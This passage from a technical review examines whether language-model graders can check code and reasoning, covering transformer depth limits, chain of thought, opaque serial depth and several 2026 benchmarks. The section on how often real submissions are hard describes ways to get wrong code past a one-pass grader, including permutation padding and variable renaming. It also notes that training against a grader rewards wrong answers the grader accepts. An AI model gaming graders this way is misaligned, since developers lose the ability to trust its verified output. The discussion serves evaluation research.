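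This gap appears to fit the theory, since AceCodeRM grades in a single pass, but differences in training and in the amount of reasoning also contribute to it. AceCodeRM was trained on code from GPT-4o and then had to judge subtler mistakes by stronger models. Several judges that wrote a short explanation before the verdict also scored below 60 percent. The benchmark doesn't report accuracy by number of execution steps.

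Liu and Gao made a cleaner comparison in a preliminary experiment, asking deepseek-chat to predict the outputs of the same short Python programs with and without step-by-step reasoning. On 50 programs from CRUXEval, it got 88 percent right when it answered directly and 98 percent when it reasoned step by step. On 85 programs from another set, the figures were 89 and 100 percent. The samples are small, but they show that the model could usually follow these programs without writing out any steps.

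Its written reasoning contained no mistakes about the code's structure in 337 checked statements. The few errors were about specific values during a run, such as how many times a loop had repeated.

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (ICLR 2026) compares models that predict correctness directly with models that write unit tests, and finds that both struggle on harder problems. Harder problems don't always lead to longer runs, so this result doesn't show that the number of execution steps causes the difficulty either.

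*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) separates following the code from understanding the problem. Its method, TRAILS, runs a submission on several inputs and asks the model whether each output is right, showing it only the specification, the input and the output. The paper compares TRAILS with two methods that judge the code without running it. One asks the model to reason step by step, and the other, HoarePrompt, has it describe the program's state at each step.

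The tests used three open models on 119 tasks from LiveCodeBench and 161 from CoCoClaNeL, both collections of competition problems. The results are correlations between verdicts and the truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

| Method | Runs the code | LiveCodeBench | CoCoClaNeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | no | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| HoarePrompt | no | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.22 to 0.27 |
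| TRAILS | yes | 0.51 to 0.66 | 0.25 to 0.43 |

All three methods let the model reason before its verdict, so none of the scores come from a single-pass grader. Supplying the outputs from running the code helped every model on both collections, which suggests following the code was part of the difficulty. The correlations on CoCoClaNeL stayed low even with those outputs, so the models also had trouble with what the problems required. The comparison slightly favours TRAILS, because Tambon and Papadakis chose its acceptance threshold after seeing which one worked best.

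Accuracy by number of execution steps is not reported here either, but one example shows how early an error can occur. A model that reasoned step by step traced a correct function on the input "abc". It missed that a stopping condition ended the function's loop on the second round, and it got 2 instead of 1. Two rounds are far too few for circuit depth to explain the error.

The best evidence on how accuracy varies with the length of a run comes from tests in which models predict a program's output. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested 14 models on CRUXEval programs and counted the decisions in each run, such as loop conditions and the parts of an `if`. Average accuracy was 58.5 percent for runs with at most one decision and 33.7 percent for runs with more than 27.

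Accuracy declined unevenly, staying near 48 percent from about 6 to 15 decisions. The overall statistical effect was weak, and the last group contained only 75 different programs. Gemini 3 Pro didn't get worse on longer runs. The prompt asked only for the answer, but several of the models reason before they answer, so the averages mix graders that reason first with graders that don't.

Two other results fit the first two questions of the test only loosely. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports that most models almost stopped detecting property violations, such as failure to terminate, in programs of 101 to 400 lines. They still did well when the property held, so they may simply have approved most long programs. The number of lines in a program is also a poor measure of how long it runs.

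*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) tested models on written descriptions of paths through Python programs. When loop counters and labels for branch conditions were removed from the descriptions, every model got fewer than 25 percent of the paths entirely right. Even models that could reason in writing thus depended heavily on information about intermediate states.

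### How often real submissions are hard

One objection is that nobody submits a function that rearranges five variables a thousand times. A reduction shows only that the grader fails on some inputs, not that it fails on typical ones.

The data partly support this objection. In the experiment by Spiess and colleagues, about half the predictions concerned runs with at most one decision. A grader may not need to follow a run at all to judge ordinary code, since it can recognise a familiar algorithm or notice that a loop stops one item too early. Even when it does need to, a run of a few dozen steps is too short for the limit on depth to matter much.

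Short code can still run for a long time, though, and some of it looks completely ordinary:

```
for symbol in data:
    state = table[state][symbol]
```

Programmers write loops like this to read file formats and to control machines. If there are five states and each symbol rearranges them, finding the final state is the cup problem, with `data` as the list of instructions. The code has two lines, and the difficulty comes from the test input. In practice, many such tables contain symbols that reset the machine, for example at the end of a line, so the grader has to follow only the input after the last reset. A quick look at the code wouldn't reveal whether the loop is hard to judge, because that depends on the table.

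The objection loses much of its force when the author of the work can choose its form. Suppose a function is supposed to add up prices, and its author puts the following around a long block of rearrangements:

```
def total(prices):
    p, q, r, s, t = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
    # many lines that rearrange p, q, r, s, t
    return sum(prices) + (p != 1)
```

Python counts a true comparison as 1, so the total is too high by 1 whenever p no longer holds its original value. The author can pick every line but the last at random from the 60 even permutations, then choose the last line so that the whole product is either e, which makes the function correct, or a fixed 5-cycle, which makes it wrong. This takes about as much work as running the code once, and the author doesn't need to know anything about the grader.

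If the assumption of Miles and Viola's theorem holds, then at infinitely many lengths a single-pass grader can hardly do better than guess which version it has. The shortest of those lengths might be a hundred lines or a billion.

A grader can defend against this trick simply by rejecting any submission with a long block of code that serves no visible purpose, but it would also reject the correct version. This defence works less well when complicated state is normal, as in code for games, compilers or communication protocols.

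Much smaller changes already affect current models. Spiess and colleagues renamed the variables in CRUXEval programs without changing what the programs did, and GPT-5.2's accuracy at predicting outputs fell from 99 to 76 percent. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point. The number of steps stayed the same, so circuit depth can't be the reason. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar biases in models that judge code, whose verdict on the same wrong program can change with its surface form. So someone who wants wrong code accepted can often use something simpler than a permutation puzzle.

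Wrong answers can get past a grader even when their author doesn't intend to deceive it. If a developer trains a code-writing model to get high scores from a grader, training rewards any wrong answers the grader accepts. More capable authors may also make mistakes that are harder to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as both authors and graders on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Even though the graders wrote out their reasoning first, they missed more of the errors when a stronger model had written the answer.

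## What changes when the grader takes more than one pass

A grader that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is no longer limited to constant depth, though this doesn't make it reliable. It runs the transformer once for every token. Each run still has a fixed number of layers, but it can read the tokens that earlier runs produced and build on them. The gain depends on how much the grader writes and on whether the text contains new results.

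### Written steps

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. The transformer writes the gates' values one at a time, starting near the inputs. At each gate, it looks up the values of the gate's inputs, which are already in the text, and combines them. Each step takes only a few layers, however deep the circuit is. The finished text contains the same gate values that satisfy Tseitin's clauses, so the grader writes the witness itself, whereas a single-pass grader would need someone else to supply it.

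The cup problem needs steps in proportion to the number of swaps, because each step can write one running product. Matching a regular expression is similar, except that each step can write the matching program's current state.

With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve every problem in P, including evaluating circuits and running code with a polynomial step limit. They can't do more, because running that many passes takes only polynomial time. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) credits this equivalence with P to Li and colleagues and to a separate paper by Merrill and Sabharwal. Polynomially many steps are therefore not enough for undecidable checks or, unless P = NP, for deciding whether two loop-free programs agree on every input.

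Li and colleagues show that a log-precision transformer with O(log n) written steps stays in TC0, so very short chains add nothing in theory. One way to see why is to run many copies of the model in parallel, one for each possible chain. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V) chains of c·log₂ n tokens, which is polynomial in n. A circuit can test them all at once by checking, at every position, whether the model would write that token after the ones before it. If the model always picks its most likely token, exactly one chain passes, and the circuit returns the verdict the model gives after that chain.

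This argument matters little in practice. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ chains, so writing ten tokens could still help a real grader a great deal.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on modular addition, permutation composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. When the models wrote out their steps, they solved all four tasks once they had more than a few layers. Without written steps, they needed far more layers for the last three tasks or failed at them completely.

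### Blank tokens, repeated layers and recurrent states

Some developers add filler tokens to the input, such as a row of dots, to give a model more room to compute. London and Kanade show that each filler token can act as a gate or a wire, and that two layers of the transformer carry out one level of a circuit. With enough filler tokens, log-precision transformers can therefore compute everything in TC0. They can't compute anything outside TC0, because filler tokens make the circuit wider but not deeper.

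Blank tokens can still help with checks inside TC0. London and Kanade trained two-layer decoders to tell whether the number of ones in a text is odd. The models learned the task with blank tokens but apparently couldn't learn it without them.

Repeating the same block of layers adds depth. Svete and colleagues prove that when the layers repeat about log n times, log-precision transformers with polynomial padding match TC1, the class of polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth O(log n). TC1 contains NC1, L and NL, so these transformers can compose permutations, evaluate formulas and decide connectivity. Repeating the layers (log n)² or (log n)³ times gives larger classes, but even their union probably doesn't contain the P-complete problems.

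A grader that writes log n tokens stays in TC0, while one that repeats its layers log n times probably goes beyond it. Each repetition passes on more information, because it carries forward a vector for every position in the text, while a written token carries only one choice from a fixed vocabulary.

Recurrent networks such as DeltaNet add depth by updating a stored state at every token. DeltaNet can swap two stored values, as in the Python sessions, only if an eigenvalue of its update matrix, 1 − β, can be negative, which requires β to exceed 1.

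*M2RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work on these eigenvalues. Networks of this type with only positive eigenvalues can't tell whether a count is odd or even, while a version of DeltaNet that allows negative ones learned to compose permutations in S3 and S5. Another extension applies several reflections at each token, and four are enough for any permutation of five objects, since each can swap two of them.

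These updates are linear, so a computer can group the matrix products in any way and compute many of them in parallel during training. Mishra and colleagues' own design, M²RNN, applies a non-linear function at every step. Such networks can simulate any machine with a fixed amount of memory, but they must process a text in order, which makes training slower. M²RNN tracked permutations in S3 perfectly on sequences longer than those in its training. This doesn't show that it can do more than a transformer in principle, because the S3 word problem is in TC0.

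| What the model adds to a single pass | What it can compute | Checks that come within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Blank tokens | TC0 | none outside TC0 |
| O(log n) written tokens | TC0 | none outside TC0 |
| Written tokens proportional to n | at least every regular language | the cup problem |
| About log n repetitions of its layers, with padding | TC1 | formulas, connectivity |
| A recurrent state with suitable updates | at least the S5 word problem | the cup problem |
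| Polynomially many written tokens | P | circuits, code with a polynomial step limit |

### The ceiling of a task

These results concern what some transformer can do with a chain of thought. He and colleagues ask what a given transformer, already trained, can still do when its chain is gone. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it. For inputs of length n, this is

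the highest probability that C(x) is the right answer to x

over all randomized threshold circuits C with depth at most d and size at most nˢ. The probability is over random inputs and the circuit's own random bits. The constants d and s have to be fixed first, because at any single length a large enough circuit could simply list every answer.

A procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is a circuit of this kind, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for some d and s. If TC0 ≠ NC1 in the strong form that He and colleagues assume, the ceiling for long random words over A5 is barely above 1/60, the accuracy of guessing. For solvable groups, the ceiling is 1. He and colleagues use this bound to prove three theorems, none of which depends on how the transformer was trained.

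The first, *necessity*, covers replacing a finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler or a restatement of the question. If a constant-depth circuit can produce the replacement, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The original chain no longer affects the answer, so the model would do just as well without writing it. That leaves one shallow step to produce the replacement and one pass to answer.

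The second, *depth*, concerns attempts to imitate the chain. Suppose a shallow circuit writes chains that resemble the model's own, and let η be the average distance between the two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

accuracy of the model − ceiling ≤ η

A model that gets 95 percent of long A5 words right must therefore write chains at a distance of at least about 0.93 from anything a shallow circuit could write in a fixed number of parallel rounds.

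The third, *locality*, holds because the model gives its answer in one pass after the chain ends. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does. The chain must already contain any serial work that one pass can't do.

He and colleagues tested the theorems on four-layer transformers that wrote out every running product. With this chain of products, the models solved words over A5 of every length up to 128. With filler, random tokens or a fixed template in its place, they got between 1.5 and 1.9 percent right, close to the 1.7 percent expected from guessing. Models then trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer fell from 71–80 percent to the same level.

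This agrees with the necessity theorem, but a drop in accuracy after erasing the chain doesn't prove that the task needs one. Erasing it reduced accuracy to chance on every group, even Z60, where models trained without a chain got every product right. The models trained with a chain had learned to rely on it whether or not the task required it.

Only models that wrote every running product succeeded, and those that wrote every k-th product stayed at chance. The theorems don't explain this difference. For a fixed k, multiplying k elements takes one lookup in a fixed table, so writing every second product should be enough. Training probably failed to find a method that these models could have expressed.

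Written reasoning helped the Qwen3 models a great deal on short A5 problems stated in words, but the gain shrank as the problems got longer. With its full reasoning chain, Qwen3-32B solved 62 percent of problems with four elements and 29 percent with eight, compared with at most 3 percent without a chain. Beyond eight elements, no Qwen3 model in the test exceeded 7.5 percent, even with its full chain.

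### Erasing chains on mathematics problems

He and colleagues then tested four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. They replaced the text of each model's chain and forced it to answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American competition for school students, and 69 on the 2025 edition.

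The models still solved 13 to 33 percent of the MATH-500 problems without a chain, and the largest model solved the most. Other models of the same depth might do better, and nobody knows the best possible one-pass accuracy on these benchmarks. So, as with Z60, we can't conclude that every problem the models lost without a chain needs serial work.

Keeping only the beginning of the chain gave Qwen3-32B these results on AIME 2024:

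| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Problems with the right answer already in that part |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy stayed slightly below the share of problems whose answer the model had already written. This fits the locality theorem, since the model's last pass seems mostly to have copied an answer from the text.

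Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, because the models could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled chains. He et al. explain that restoring the order would take serial work. But the failure doesn't reveal much about depth, because a random shuffle also destroys information, including which of many numbers was the answer, and produces text unlike anything the models had seen in training.

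### Scoring a finished solution in one pass

Locality helps a grader that receives a solution with all its steps, because the solution may already include the hardest serial work. But the theorem is about reading an answer from a chain, which is easier than checking that the answer is right. A grader could find the sentence "so the ball is under cup 5" in one pass without testing any of the steps that lead to it. To check the claim, it also has to confirm that every step follows.

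Whether a single-pass grader can check a solution depends on the largest gap between the steps. Suppose a solution to a cup problem with 1,000 swaps gives the ball's position after each of the first 600, then says "after the remaining 400 swaps, the ball is under cup 5". A circuit can check the first 600 positions in parallel, but checking the last line is a new cup problem with 400 swaps. He and colleagues point out that if gaps like this grow with the input, no single-pass process reward model can reliably grade the step without redoing the missing serial work, which it can't do in one pass.

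The same solution can therefore be easy or hard to grade depending on how much of it the grader sees. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then give the user a short summary. Grading the summary alone could be as hard as solving the problem again, while the full reasoning might contain everything needed to grade the solution in a single pass. The grader could also write out the missing steps itself.

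He and colleagues expect one pass to be enough for the tasks Jev is meant for, such as classification and routing requests. On such tasks, a chain takes many passes and may not improve accuracy.

### How much models do without writing

The MATH-500 results suggest that larger models can solve more problems without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expresses this ability as a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people.

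Improvement from one model to the next doesn't contradict the limit on constant-depth circuits. The limit applies to one fixed transformer on inputs of every length, whereas comparisons between models involve different transformers on inputs of limited length. For any limited length, some constant-depth circuit gives every right answer, if only by listing them all. Newer models can also learn better methods for the lengths that occur in practice. A scan, for instance, needs so few layers that models with dozens of layers have a lot of room to improve.

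The time a task takes a person is a poor measure of its serial depth, though. A person may need three minutes to compare two long lists, but a transformer can compare them at every position at once. Working through 30 swaps that depend on one another takes a person much less time, yet a large model can fail at it.

To compare depth directly, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can compute between steps that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through a readable point. When a model reasons in words, every written token counts as readable, so the longest such path lies within a single pass.

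The circuits in this definition work with numbers instead of bits, and each gate takes at most two of them. Adding T numbers therefore takes log₂ T levels, rather than the constant depth possible with threshold gates. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound of

11,322 + 20·log₂ T

on a text of T tokens. At the model's maximum length, log₂ T is 17, so the bound is 11,322 + 340 = 11,662. Doubling the length of a text adds only 20. The bound limits what the model could compute without writing, and a model may use very little of that depth.

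*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different count and finds that depth has grown slowly in open models, though one exception is Kimi-K3, which uses a variant of DeltaNet. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Added depth alone therefore probably can't explain any large improvement since GPT-4 in what these models can do without written steps.

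Designs that pass hidden vectors from one run to the next could increase opaque depth much faster. DiffusionGemma, for example, revises a whole block of text up to 48 times and passes both tokens and vectors between revisions. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) puts its opaque depth at up to 608,016 if people can't read those vectors, compared with 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model.

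The vectors turned out to be fairly easy to read. Engels and colleagues could reduce them to a few likely tokens per position without making the model less accurate, and most of those tokens were guesses at the final text. Counting the vectors as readable lowers the depth to 23,571. A grader with unreadable vectors could do more checking before its verdict, but people would be less likely to find out how it reached it.

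### Following a thousand events

A grader with a chain of thought can follow a text of any length if it makes no mistakes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on the S5 word problem with swaps. Each document put five people in five rooms and then listed up to 1,000 lines such as "X and Y swapped rooms". The model had to give everyone's final room without running code, and an answer counted only if all five rooms were right.

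Ten models reasoned through five documents of 1,000 swaps each:

| Model | Documents solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B, Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |

In one document everyone happened to end up in their original room, so "nobody moved" would have been correct. Nemotron-3-Ultra reached its 32,768-token limit on every document before answering. The other low-scoring models finished but gave wrong rooms.

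The length of Sonnet 5.5's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps, as the theory suggests. The median length was about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000, or around 30 tokens per swap.

Lee's tests of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, on permutations of five items show how errors accumulate. Without visible reasoning, the model got only 3 of 100 sequences of two permutations right, usually because it repeated the latest permutation instead of combining the two. With reasoning, it got 96 right. It also solved every sequence of 8, 16 or 32 permutations, but only 6 of 8 sequences of 128 and 1 of 4 sequences of 256.

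If errors are independent, 6 out of 8 at length 128 corresponds to about 99.8 percent accuracy per permutation. At that rate, the model would get through 1,000 permutations without an error about one time in ten. The samples at the longest lengths are too small for a precise estimate, but even a small error rate matters because each state depends on the earlier ones.

The models could read the individual swaps. Lee split the documents into 50-line pieces and asked six of these ten models, plus gpt-4.1-mini, only to list the swaps in each piece. An ordinary program then combined the results. All seven models solved every document this way. For Sonnet 5.5, this reduced the median time for 1,000 swaps from 136 seconds to 10 and the cost by 55 percent.

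A grader could use the same division of labour, but it works only if the steps are easy to extract. The format of these documents was so regular that a simple text pattern and a short program also solved all 15 of them, five at each length. Extraction is harder from ordinary writing. On 500 free-form comments from issue trackers, a 4-billion-parameter model that Lee had adapted for the task identified the recorded value 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 61.0 percent for a baseline that used how often values occurred in the same projects.
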